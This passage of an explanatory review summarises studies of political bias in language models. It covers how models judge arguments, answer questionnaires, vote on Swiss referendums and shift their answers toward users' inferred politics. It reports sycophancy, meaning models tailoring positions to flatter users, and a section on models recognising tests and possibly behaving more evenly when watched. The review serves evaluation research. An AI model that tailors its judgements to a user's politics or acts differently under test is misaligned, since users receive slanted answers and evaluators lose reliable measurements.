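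The average bias score in English was 6% towards the left without examples, 3% with 8 examples and 4% with 32. A score of 6% means the models accepted about six more left-leaning arguments than right-leaning ones out of every 100 on each side. In the table, minus signs indicate a bias towards the left.

| Model | Bias, no examples | Bias, 32 examples | Valid arguments judged correctly, 32 examples | Invalid arguments judged correctly, 32 examples |
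|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | −10% | −9% | 91% | 28% |
| Llama 3 8B | −9% | −7% | 84% | 42% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | −4% | −4% | 87% | 54% |
| Llama 3 70B | −4% | −4% | 90% | 84% |
| Gemma 2 27B | −4% | −4% | 91% | 81% |
| Gemma 2 9B | −5% | +3% | 77% | 92% |
| GPT-4o mini | −2% | −6% | 73% | 96% |
| GPT-4o | −2% | 0% | 99% | 97% |

The models with the largest bias were also among the worst at the task. Mistral 7B accepted most arguments, good or bad, and accepted left-leaning ones slightly more often. GPT-4o showed almost no bias, but the bias score counts only mistakes, so a model that is right 98% of the time can't score more than about 4% in either direction, even if all its mistakes favour one side. GPT-4o's result therefore shows that it judged these simple arguments fairly, but not that it would be fair on arguments that leave more room for error, as most slippery slope arguments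 do.

Gubelmann and Karray found a statistically significant bias towards the left in 11 of the 16 configurations. Their test treats each model's answers, about 9,600 in most cases, as independent evidence, although they all come from 96 basic arguments. These arguments compare only two pairs of American politicians, Nikki Haley with Kamala Harris and Donald Trump with Joe Biden, and none concludes that a policy is good or bad. Chance is unlikely to explain a bias this consistent across models, but the models may have been responding to these politicians or their parties rather than to left-wing and right-wing ideas.

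The political conclusion also affected the models' judgements less than an irrelevant sentence did. When the researchers added "the sun rises every day" to valid arguments, the models judged about 20% of them correctly without worked examples and about 60% with 32. If such a model graded essays, a student who included irrelevant material could therefore lose far more marks than one who argued for the unfavoured party.

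The researchers had expected more bias in material inferences, whose quality can depend on a reader's perspective, but the average bias was 3% for material inferences and 5% for formal ones. They see this as a sign that the models relied on shortcuts instead of logical concepts. The wording may also have contributed, because the valid formal arguments contain the premise that every politician in one party is superior to every politician in the other. A model might reject that premise as false and then wrongly call the argument invalid. In the material arguments, the speaker says only "I think" one party is more competent on certain issues, which is harder to dispute.

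### Swiss politicians and poker players

Gubelmann and Karray also wrote a German version about Swiss politics, with the left-wing Social Democrats and the right-wing Swiss People's Party in place of the Democrats and Republicans. With 32 examples, accuracy was about ten percentage points lower than in English. The average bias went from 3% in favour of the left without examples to 1% in favour of the right with 32. Both the language and the country changed, so the results can't show which made the difference. Models may handle German less consistently, or they may have weaker associations with Swiss politicians than with Trump and Biden.

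As a control, the researchers replaced the politicians with chess and poker players. The conclusion of one argument was that the chess champion Magnus Carlsen was a better tactician than the poker player Phil Ivey. Without examples, the models favoured chess players by 7%, slightly more than they favoured Democrats in the main test. With 32 examples, the preference for chess players almost disappeared, while the political bias was still 4%.

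The control shows that models can favour one group in non-political arguments too. It also gives some evidence for the researchers' conclusion that the political preference is harder to remove. But they ran the control only once and the political arguments three times, and some models' political bias changed a lot with the number of examples.

### Newer models and unbelievable conclusions

All these models date from 2024 or earlier, and no one appears to have repeated the test on newer ones. Some later models show much less belief bias, a related weakness that involves judging an argument by whether its conclusion is believable. For example, "All fish can fly; salmon are fish; therefore, salmon can fly" is valid, but a careless judge might reject it because salmon can't fly.

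*Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (2025) compared models' accuracy on arguments where logic and intuition agree and arguments where they conflict. Llama 3.3 70B scored 85% when they agreed and 54% when they conflicted. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 100% and 99%, and the small open model GPT-OSS-20B scored 99% and 98%.

These arguments weren't political, but if models can set aside what they know about the world when they judge validity, they can probably also set aside a preference for one party in an argument as simple as those about Haley and Harris. A current model would probably do very well on the formal half of Gubelmann and Karray's test. A high score there would be weak evidence of how well it judges slippery slope arguments, whose quality rarely depends on validity.

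### Judging cause and effect

A model may judge logic fairly and still overestimate how well some policies work. *Ideological Bias in LLMs' Economic Causal Reasoning* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026) examined economic questions on which supporters of government intervention and of free markets would expect different answers. For example, a supporter of free markets would expect a higher minimum wage to reduce hiring, while a supporter of intervention might expect employment not to fall. The researchers took the correct answers from empirical studies in leading economics and finance journals.

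One study compared the accuracy of 20 models on 878 findings that fitted either a pro-intervention or a pro-market view. On average, the models judged 70% of the pro-intervention findings correctly and 60% of the pro-market ones. Seventeen models were more accurate on the pro-intervention findings. The gap was largest for healthcare, at 20 percentage points, and almost absent for trade, at 1 point. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 were slightly more accurate on the pro-market findings.

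The gap remained when the researchers matched the two sets by topic and difficulty, but ideology may not be the cause. The pro-intervention answer was correct in 58% of the 878 cases. A model that knew nothing about the individual studies and guessed that answer 58% of the time would be right on 58% of the pro-intervention findings and 42% of the pro-market ones, a gap of 16 points. The models' answers favoured intervention at about the same rate, 59.5%. They may have learned what economists usually find and relied on it too heavily in cases that differed.

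Either explanation could affect the grading of slippery slope arguments, though Lee and colleagues didn't test any. Suppose a speaker warns that a higher minimum wage would reduce hiring, and that the resulting unemployment would lead to costly new welfare programmes. A model that underestimates the effect on hiring would give the warning too low a grade, even if it applied the same standard to left-leaning warnings. Researchers can detect the problem by asking the model to estimate each step separately and comparing its estimates with the evidence.

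### Accepting an argument in a debate

The difference between left-leaning and right-leaning positions was much larger when models took part in debates. In *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates* (Elbouanani, Taleb and colleagues, 2026), simulated users argued with four open models from the Qwen and Llama families about the 62 statements of the Political Compass Test. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote arguments for and against each statement, and other models judged whether each reply accepted the user's argument.

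In their first replies, the models accepted 40% of arguments for progressive positions and 7% of arguments for conservative ones. By the fifth reply, they accepted 68% and 27%. The final gap of 42 percentage points is about ten times the average bias that Gubelmann and Karray found with 32 examples.

Debating is a very different task from grading an argument, though. In a debate, a model that already favours a progressive position has a reason to accept an argument for it, but a grader should judge an argument's validity regardless of its conclusion. A debating model can also rate a conservative argument as good but the other side's as better. Elbouanani and colleagues didn't ask the models to grade the arguments, so the 42 points may mostly measure which positions the models favour. Still, someone who wants to know whether an argument about gun registration is any good may ask "What do you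 think of this?", and a model could then answer as a debater instead of a grader.

### When the parties take sides

In motivated reasoning, a person's wish to reach a particular conclusion affects how they weigh information. *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* gave ten models the materials from four political experiments on people. In two of the experiments, participants rated the strength of the arguments from 1 to 7.

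A 2013 experiment used strong and weak arguments about oil drilling and the DREAM Act. Some participants also read that the two parties disagreed, either mildly or sharply. Only those who read that the parties were sharply divided moved towards their own party's position and rated the arguments for it higher, even though the arguments themselves were the same.

The researchers compared the models with Democratic participants because earlier work had found that most models lean left. They used Kendall's tau, which measures how closely two rankings agree, from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for the same order, to compare how strongly the models and these participants preferred arguments in favour to arguments against across versions of the experiment. For the seven models with enough answers, tau ranged from 0.23 to 0.52, so the models' ratings partly agreed with the participants' but often differed.

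The other experiment, from 2016, concerned a tax cut and an education bill. All participants who read about the same proposal saw the same arguments, but the researchers varied which party endorsed it, how divided the parties were and how much it would affect the participant. These details influenced how people rated the arguments. The models' ratings were almost unrelated to people's, with tau between −0.08 and 0.18.

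The human pattern is itself a bias, so a model is not at fault for matching it poorly. In the 2016 experiment, an impartial judge would have given the same arguments the same ratings in every version. Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude 3 Haiku and Mistral Small 4 came fairly close to this, but the other models' ratings varied a lot between versions. Most models also failed to rate the 2013 experiment's strong arguments consistently above its weak ones, so they resembled neither partisans nor careful judges. Some of the variation may be noise, because most versions of the experiments had only about 50 answers from each model.

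People's opinions of a policy closely followed their ratings of the arguments, with a tau of 0.79 in the 2013 experiment and 0.90 in the 2016 one. The models' taus were lower, ranging from 0.38 to 0.77 in the 2013 experiment and from 0.19 to 0.66 in the 2016 one. Models may be worse at using their own assessments, but people's taus may also be higher partly because people give good ratings to arguments for positions they already hold, which would be a fault in an essay grader.

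Refusals also limit what the replication shows. Claude Haiku 4.5 answered too few questions to be included in any of the main comparisons, and only three of the ten models answered enough in all four experiments. The results therefore provide little evidence about models that decline to give political opinions, even though the same models might still grade an essay.

### Neutral answers and partisan grades

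Declining to take a side in an answer doesn't guarantee neutrality in a grade. Radharapu, Revel and colleagues (2025), in *Arbiters of Ambivalence*, gave five models questions on which people disagree, including 100 from ProCon, the website that MILLSTONE also used. They compared what each model did in four roles:

- answering the question, with "debatable" as an option
- comparing two short texts for opposite sides, with a tie as an option
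- scoring each text separately from 0 to 10
- judging a three-round debate, with a tie as an option

Other copies of the same model generated the texts and debates. For the three judging roles, a tie or two equal scores counted as neutral. The table shows how many percentage points neutrality on controversial questions fell compared with answering directly.

| Model | Comparing two texts | Scoring texts separately | Judging a debate |
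|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | −84 | −46 | −75 |
| GPT-4o | −79 | −61 | −58 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | −90 | −55 | −71 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −96 | −66 | −35 |
| Mistral 7B | −87 | −68 | −59 |

Radharapu and colleagues conclude that the neutrality of direct answers may be a façade. But part of the drop occurs because one text is usually a little better than the other, and choosing the better text doesn't necessarily mean taking a side on the issue. The researchers observed that the quality of the reasoning and its presentation affected judges' choices. Separating the two explanations would require pairs in which the better text sometimes supports one side and sometimes the other.

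The choice of judge affected the tie rate much more than the choice of debaters did. Across all the subjects in the benchmark, GPT-4o called a tie in 33% to 40% of debates, depending on which of the five models had argued. Claude 3.5 Haiku did so in 8% to 11%, and Llama 3.1 8B in 62% to 65%. But a tie rate doesn't show which side won the other debates, so it can't show whether a judge favoured the left.

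Some of the judges' reasoning suggests another preference, for legal precedent. The judges relied on constitutional precedent when considering whether children born in the United States to undocumented immigrants should be citizens, and whether to remove "In God We Trust" from the currency. When the study appeared, precedent supported the existing practice in both cases, which suits the left on citizenship and the right on the motto.

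### Voting on real proposals

The clearest evidence that models prefer the status quo comes from Switzerland, where citizens vote on national proposals several times a year. In *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, Barmettler (2026) gave models a Swiss election questionnaire and then asked leading models to vote on 48 real proposals from 2021 to 2026. The main test used each proposal's short official summary in German.

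The models agreed most with left-wing parties on the questionnaire, as in many earlier studies, but most of them agreed more with centre and centre-right parties on the referendums. The eight models that answered both sets favoured the Social Democrats over the centrist party Die Mitte by 4 percentage points on the questionnaire, but favoured Die Mitte by 22 points on the referendums. A model's position on the questionnaire didn't predict which parties it agreed with on the referendums, though with only eight models, a moderate relationship could easily have gone unnoticed.

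Grok 4.20 voted yes on only 3 of the 48 proposals, and Mistral Large on 8. Both rejected proposals from either political direction:

| Model | Voted no on progressive proposals | Voted no on conservative proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | 91% | 94% |
| Mistral Large | 78% | 88% |

The differences between progressive and conservative proposals weren't statistically significant. The other six models voted yes about half the time, so not all models are strongly biased against change. The share of yes votes also depended on the prompt. Mistral's rose from 17% in German to 82% in Romansh, a language with about 60,000 regular speakers, although it refused to answer many of the Romansh questions. Grok's rose from 6% to 25% when the prompt included the full official text, which contains arguments from both sides.

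Caution about changing the status quo may also explain part of the move to the centre. Swiss left-wing parties recommended a yes vote more often than other parties. A model that became more cautious when it faced a specific proposal would therefore agree less with the left, even if its political values stayed the same. Barmettler suggests this explanation but didn't test it directly.

### What a dislike of change would do to slippery slope judgements

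No study has tested how a bias against change affects a model's judgement of slippery slope arguments, so what follows is inference. These arguments oppose some change, so a model with this bias may favour their conclusions and accept them on less evidence. It would then be too lenient towards bad slippery slope arguments from both the left and the right.

A matched pair could miss this fault. Volokh's two speakers both oppose a new law. A model that favoured arguments against new laws might rate both arguments two points too high. A researcher who compared the ratings would correctly find no political bias between the two, but would miss that the model was too lenient on both.

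With real arguments, a bias against change could look like political bias. Suppose a model accepts 60% of arguments against change and 40% of arguments for it, whatever their politics or quality. On an issue where the left wants reform, 80 of 100 right-leaning arguments and 20 of 100 left-leaning ones might oppose change, with the rest supporting it. The model would accept 48 + 8 = 56 of the right-leaning arguments and 12 + 32 = 44 of the left-leaning ones. On an issue where the right wanted reform, the figures would be reversed.

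However, a model that votes against change may not accept warnings about it. It could reject a proposal because of its cost and still call every slippery-slope argument a fallacy. The models in *Clash of Languages* hedged more when they argued against proposals than when they argued for them, which doesn't suggest that they generally favour arguments against change. A bias for or against change probably affects reductios less, because many of them attack a factual claim or a principle instead of a reform.

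Researchers could test whether a model favours the status quo by changing which policy is already in place. In one version, the invented country of Velia has no gun register and its government proposes one. In the other, Velia has had a register for twenty years and its government proposes to abolish it. In both, forecasters put the chance of a total gun ban at 15% with a register and 5% without one, and a speaker concludes that Velia should not have a register. Because the risk and the political direction are the same in both versions, a model that rates the argument much higher when there is no register yet is probably giving extra weight to the status quo. A small difference could be reasonable because setting up a register and abolishing one have different costs, so the test should state those costs and keep them equal.

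## How the user's political identity affects a model's answer

A model may give a right-leaning argument a low score because of the argument's conclusion or, if the model is sycophantic, because of the person presenting it. Omitting the user's politics from the prompt doesn't rule out sycophancy, since the model can infer them from the argument, much as readers inferred speakers' views in Haigh and colleagues' study.

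Suppose a model gives left-leaning arguments one extra point, and gives two extra points to any argument whose conclusion the user seems to share. Two equally good arguments that each deserve a five would get these scores:

| Whom the model assumes it is talking to | Left-leaning argument | Right-leaning argument | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone with no clear politics | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Someone on the left | 8 | 5 | 3 |
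| Someone on the right | 6 | 7 | −1 |
| Someone who agrees with the argument they send | 8 | 7 | 1 |

The preference for left-leaning conclusions is worth one point in every row, but a researcher who doesn't state the user's politics could measure a gap of 3 or −1. If the researcher tests each argument with a left-wing and a right-wing user and averages the scores, the left-leaning conclusion gets 7 and the right-leaning one gets 6, a gap that matches the one-point preference.

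### Changing only the asker

*Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, by Petter Törnberg and Michelle Schimmel, tests how much a model's answers depend on who is asking. They gave six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, three questionnaires: the Political Compass Test, 25 questions from Pew's Political Typology quiz, and 1,540 questions from Pew surveys that show how Democrats and Republicans answered. When the prompt contained no information about the asker, all six models leaned left on all three questionnaires.

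Törnberg and Schimmel then repeated the two quizzes and the 500 survey questions on which the parties differed most, adding one sentence at the start. One version was "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question." Another used "progressive Democrat" in place of "conservative Republican." The questions and answer options stayed the same. They collected 30,990 responses across the whole experiment.

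| Asker | Survey answers closer to Democrats' than to Republicans' |
|---|---|
| Not described | 70% to 77%, depending on the model |
| Progressive Democrat | 85% to 93% |
| Conservative Republican | 14% to 43% |

The conservative sentence lowered the share by 28 to 62 percentage points. On the Political Compass Test, it moved every model except GPT-4o to the right of centre. Describing the asker as a university researcher auditing AI changed the share by no more than 5 points, so the models weren't just reacting to any added description.

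A model may treat the conservative sentence partly as a request for a conservative's view. Törnberg and Schimmel accept that this probably explains some of the effect.

They also measured how far the models' answers moved towards those of the asker's party, and found that the shift was about eight times as large for conservative askers as for progressive ones. They attribute this to models treating the asker as left-leaning by default, so that the word "progressive" adds little information. In a follow-up on the 30 most partisan questions, the models had to pick the answer the asker wanted to hear. With no description of the asker, they picked the answer typical of Democrats 75% of the time, compared with 87% for a progressive asker and 19% for a conservative one.

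Two other results count against this explanation. When the models described the default asker, 94% of the descriptions mentioned a researcher, pollster or someone similar, but the average political rating was 3.9 on a scale from 1 (very liberal) to 7 (very conservative), near the midpoint. The models apparently predicted that a centrist would want a Democrat's answer. That prediction may have just been the answer they were about to give, since they stated both in the same reply.

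Describing the asker as a more ordinary person also made little difference. The conservative sentence moved answers 0.47 away from Democrats' answers, while "an ordinary American" and a retiree each moved them about 0.03, and a student doing homework hardly moved them at all. If the left lean came mainly from assuming that a researcher was asking, these descriptions should have removed much more of it.

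### Little room on the left

A simpler explanation for the eight-to-one ratio is that the models started near the left end and had little room to move further left. Törnberg and Schimmel report that models with a stronger left lean moved further right for conservative users (a correlation of 0.80) and less far left for progressive ones (−0.79). They argue that this rules out models resisting conservative users. But they also say that a limit on leftward movement would produce both correlations, so the correlations aren't evidence for their explanation over the simpler one.

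The size of the asymmetry depends heavily on how one measures it:

| Measure | Progressive asker | Conservative asker | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Movement towards the asker's party | 0.010 | 0.081 | 8 to 1 |
| Change in the share of answers closer to Democrats' | 15.5 points | 45 points | 3 to 1 |
| Part of the available room used | 58% | 61% | 1 to 1 |

The last two rows use the midpoints of the published ranges, which are 73.5% with no description of the user, 89% for a progressive user and 28.5% for a conservative one. From 73.5%, the share can rise by at most 26.5 points or fall by at most 73.5. Describing the user as progressive raised it by 15.5 points, and describing the user as conservative lowered it by 45. Each change is about three-fifths of the largest possible in that direction.

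Another problem with the distance measure is that it compares a model's single answer with the range of answers Democrats give. Suppose 40% of Democrats strongly favour a policy, 40% favour it and 20% oppose it. A model that answers "favour" is 0.6 steps away from them on average. If it moves left to "strongly favour", it is 0.8 steps away. The measure can therefore miss leftward movement or count it as movement away from Democrats. When Törnberg and Schimmel averaged four runs, the progressive sentence barely changed the average distance from Democrats, and a ratio with a denominator that close to zero means little.

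The large shift for conservative askers is well established. The ratio is poor evidence that models accommodate conservatives more readily than progressives.

### Moving towards users and ending up on their side

Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, seem to report the opposite asymmetry. They gave 15 open-weight models requests from users whose preferences the models could see. In one request, a user wants arguments to make at a county meeting about resettling 200 Afghan refugees. When the user's message described their politics, 13 of the 15 models followed liberal preferences more often than conservative ones. The largest gap was 31 percentage points, but seven models had gaps under 10 points.

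The two results are compatible because one measures how many answers change and the other measures how often the answers match the user's politics. Suppose a model gives left-leaning answers to 70 of 100 questions when the prompt says nothing about the user, 90 when it says the user is liberal and 20 when it says the user is conservative. The model shifts 20 answers towards the liberal and 50 towards the conservative, but its answers match the liberal's politics 90 times and the conservative's only 80 times.

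At the midpoints in Törnberg and Schimmel's figures, models sided with progressive askers on 89% of questions and with conservative askers on about 71%, even though their answers moved much further for conservatives. A model whose default answers lean left can produce both results without being more sycophantic toward either group.

Gema and colleagues also left out cases where the model took a firm position without knowing the user's preference. This removes many of the questions on which a left-leaning model would have to change its answer most to agree with a conservative user. But a model that takes no firm position may still lean slightly left, so the remaining gap could reflect either that lean or a stronger response to liberal users. The political part of the test also has only 20 scenarios.

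Following the user's preference can be reasonable in these scenarios, since someone preparing a speech may want arguments for their own side. But it would be a fault if the model were asked to grade those arguments.

A model's written reasoning doesn't reliably show that it has tailored an answer to the user. In one version of the refugee scenario, GPT-OSS-120B could see earlier messages in which the user sympathised with refugees. In its reasoning, it planned "balanced" talking points and never mentioned these sympathies, but it then wrote a one-sided case for accepting the refugees. When the earlier messages were conservative instead, it wrote a case against accepting them. Researchers therefore need to compare answers to different users instead of relying on the explanation in any one answer.

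### Presenting both sides as the user's view

A model may also agree with a user because it favors that view whatever the user says. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (Buchan, 2026) distinguishes this from sycophancy by having the user take one side of a question in one conversation and the opposite side in another. Llama 3 8B agreed 90% of the time with a user who thought books were better than movies and disagreed about as often with a user who thought the reverse, so it seems to have a stable preference for books. On cats versus dogs and tea versus coffee, it usually agreed with whichever side the user took.

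The lower of the two agreement rates can serve as a simple score. It is high for a model that agrees with both users and near zero for one that always holds the same view. Buchan's prompt asked the model to act as a friend in a casual conversation, which encourages agreement. The test also used one small model from 2024 and mostly non-political topics, so the method is more useful here than the figures.

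The same method could test how a model judges arguments. One user tells the model that the warning about gun registration is a good argument, and another tells it that the argument is bad. A model that agrees with both is sycophantic. If it gives both users the same verdict, but rates left-leaning arguments as good and equally strong right-leaning ones as bad, the arguments' political direction is affecting its verdicts.

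Buchan also tried to reduce sycophancy by altering the model's internal activity. This cut agreement by 89% on topics where the model had agreed with both sides, but it also cut agreement with true statements, such as "the Earth is round," by 14%. A similar intervention might make a model less willing to accept good arguments, so researchers should test for that.

### Labels, opinions and loaded words

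Users can reveal their politics by naming a group they belong to, stating an opinion or choosing certain words. Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026) compared the effects of group labels and opinions in *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*. They asked 13 models to comment on invented news items. Some prompts gave the user's political group, some gave a first-person opinion and some gave both. Other models scored each comment from −10 (far left) to +10 (far right). The table shows how much further right the comments were when the label or opinion was right-leaning than when it was left-leaning.

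| Model | Effect of the group label | Effect of the opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 15.8 | −5.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 4.6 | 10.3 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 4.0 | 8.3 |

Kimi K2.5's answers shifted strongly toward the user's political label but away from the user's stated opinion. Across the 13 models, the two effects had a correlation of −0.76, so a test using only labels would rank the models in roughly the reverse order of a test using only opinions.

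When users argued against their own side, a few models shifted toward the users' stated political identity. For example, when a user described as a "Committed Conservative" gave a left-leaning opinion, Kimi K2.5's comments moved 6.9 points to the right. A test that always pairs conservative users with right-leaning arguments would miss this behaviour.

The share of comments that omitted one side's facts or arguments also rose, from 9% with neither a label nor an opinion to 20% with a label, 28% with an opinion and 39% with both. But each opinion included an argument for one side based on facts from the news item, so Fu and colleagues can't fully separate deference to the user from persuasion by the argument.

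In *Framing the Narrative*, Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) tested separately how wording, premises and user descriptions affect models' answers. Their dataset, POLI-SHIFT, covers ten political topics in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia. They used it to test ten models and scored the answers on a five-point scale.

Changing loaded terms, such as from "undocumented migrants" to "illegal immigrants", moved the average answer by 0.74 points. It reversed the side a model took in 16.9% of pairs for open-weight models and 4.2% for closed ones. Premises that favoured opposite sides produced a larger difference, 1.14 points.

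Describing the user as liberal rather than conservative also changed the models' answers, by 0.61 points for Claude Haiku 5.5, 0.68 for GPT-6 Luna and 1.48 for Qwen 3.6 27B. The user's race, gender, age and education had much smaller effects.

Compared with neutral survey questions, wording and premises favoring what the researchers call the "pro" side moved answers by 0.74 points, while those favoring the other side moved them by only 0.23. Liberal user descriptions also moved answers towards the "pro" side, so this asymmetry is the opposite of the one Törnberg and Schimmel reported. However, the opposing premises weren't equally well supported. For example, one immigration premise is that immigrants pay more in taxes than they receive in benefits, and its counterpart is that immigration lowers wages and takes jobs from American workers. Stronger evidence for one premise could make it move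 a model's answers more, regardless of what the model infers about the user.

The way a user presents a claim can also affect a model's answer. *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein, 2026) tested 14 models on factual questions that came with a suggested answer. When the user introduced a wrong answer with "We think" and asked what "we" think, accuracy fell by 29 percentage points. Attributing the wrong answer to an expert lowered it by 16 points. The user's confidence also affected accuracy, but a user's claim to relevant expertise changed it by no more than 2 points.

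Some of the effect of "we" may come from a literal reading, because the user has just said what "we" think. The questions also had settled answers, so the effect may not be the same size for political questions. But political speakers often say "we", and a researcher who writes "we must stop this" in one side's arguments and "I oppose this" in the other's could mistake an effect of wording for political bias.

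### Refusals and longer conversations

A model can also treat users unequally by choosing whom to answer. Timoneda (2026), in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, ran 7,500 conversations with six AI systems. The simulated users revealed their views on a topic in small talk, asked a question about it and then pressed twice for a direct answer. Four systems behaved very differently on abortion:

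| System | Response to users on abortion |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Took a position and moved towards each user's view |
| Gemma 4 | Took no position with almost anyone |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Took a position with 35% of strongly conservative users and almost nobody else, but didn't move towards their view |
| Grok 4.3 | Moved towards conservatives and gave liberals centrist answers |

An average score can hide these differences. On Timoneda's scale from 0 to 10, a system that gives liberals an 8 and conservatives a 2 averages 5. A system that always answers 5 has the same average, as does one that never takes a position if the researcher scores each refusal as 5.

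Excluding refusals from a comparison of answers can also hide unequal treatment, because it leaves out the users who got no answer. In POLI-SHIFT, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite gave usable answers to only 59% of the prompts that described the user, and it failed to answer more often when the user was conservative.

The effect can spread to other topics. In the abortion conversations, users also asked about gun control without having given a view on it, and Grok's answers still shifted towards the position usually associated with the user's side. If a researcher puts both of Volokh's arguments in the same conversation, the first could therefore affect the model's judgement of the second.

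A model can sometimes infer a user's political views from past conversations. Jain, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, had 38 US college students use a chatbot for two weeks. The students then compared political explanations that two models wrote with and without access to their conversation history. The history made explanations reflect a student's views more closely only when the model could infer those views from it. GPT-4.1 Mini inferred them at least somewhat accurately for 71% of students, and Claude Sonnet 4 for 45%.

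Jain and colleagues also tested memory profiles, which are short summaries of a user that a chatbot can keep between conversations. When the models gave personal advice, these profiles raised a measure of excessive agreement by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro but had no significant effect on GPT-5.1. These results come from advice rather than argument grading, but a model that judges arguments evenly in a fresh conversation might still favour the user after weeks of use.

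### When a model recognises the test

A model might treat both sides more evenly than usual if it detects that it is being tested. Political questionnaires are easy to recognise. The models in Törnberg and Schimmel's study cited the multiple-choice format as a clue in 91% of their descriptions of the default asker.

Gema and colleagues looked for signs in models' written reasoning that they recognised they were being tested. The rate stayed below 5% in every condition for 11 of the 15 models, but when users stated their preferences directly, it reached 12.6% for Inkling and 14.1% for Kimi K2.6. The four models that exceeded 5% all came out in 2026, while the four from 2025 stayed below it. This suggests that newer models recognise tests more often, although several other 2026 models also had low rates.

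The researchers excluded the flagged answers, but this can't remove cases where a model recognises a test without writing that it has. A sharp difference between users is therefore easier to interpret than a small one. Ordinary requests spread over a conversation, as in Timoneda's experiment, are probably harder to recognise as a test than a questionnaire is.

### Adding the quality of the argument

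These studies vary users' identities and opinions, but none systematically compares good and bad arguments of the same form. They show that a model's stance can depend on the user. Like a change of stance caused by an argument alone, this doesn't establish how well the model judges the reasoning.

Sycophancy could affect that judgement in two ways. A model might accept more of every kind of argument when the user agrees with the conclusion, or it might stop distinguishing good arguments from bad. Here are two invented models that treat users who disagree identically:

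| Model and user | Good arguments accepted | Overreaching arguments accepted | Sensitivity (*d′*) | Leniency (*c*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either model, user disagrees | 60% | 15% | 1.29 | −0.39 |
| Model A, user agrees | 90% | 50% | 1.28 | +0.64 |
| Model B, user agrees | 90% | 80% | 0.44 | +1.06 |

When the user agrees with an argument's conclusion, Model A becomes more lenient but still distinguishes good arguments from bad ones just as well. Model B loses most of that ability, and it calls a bad slippery-slope argument for the user's side good four times out of five. The two models would get identical results on a test with only good arguments.
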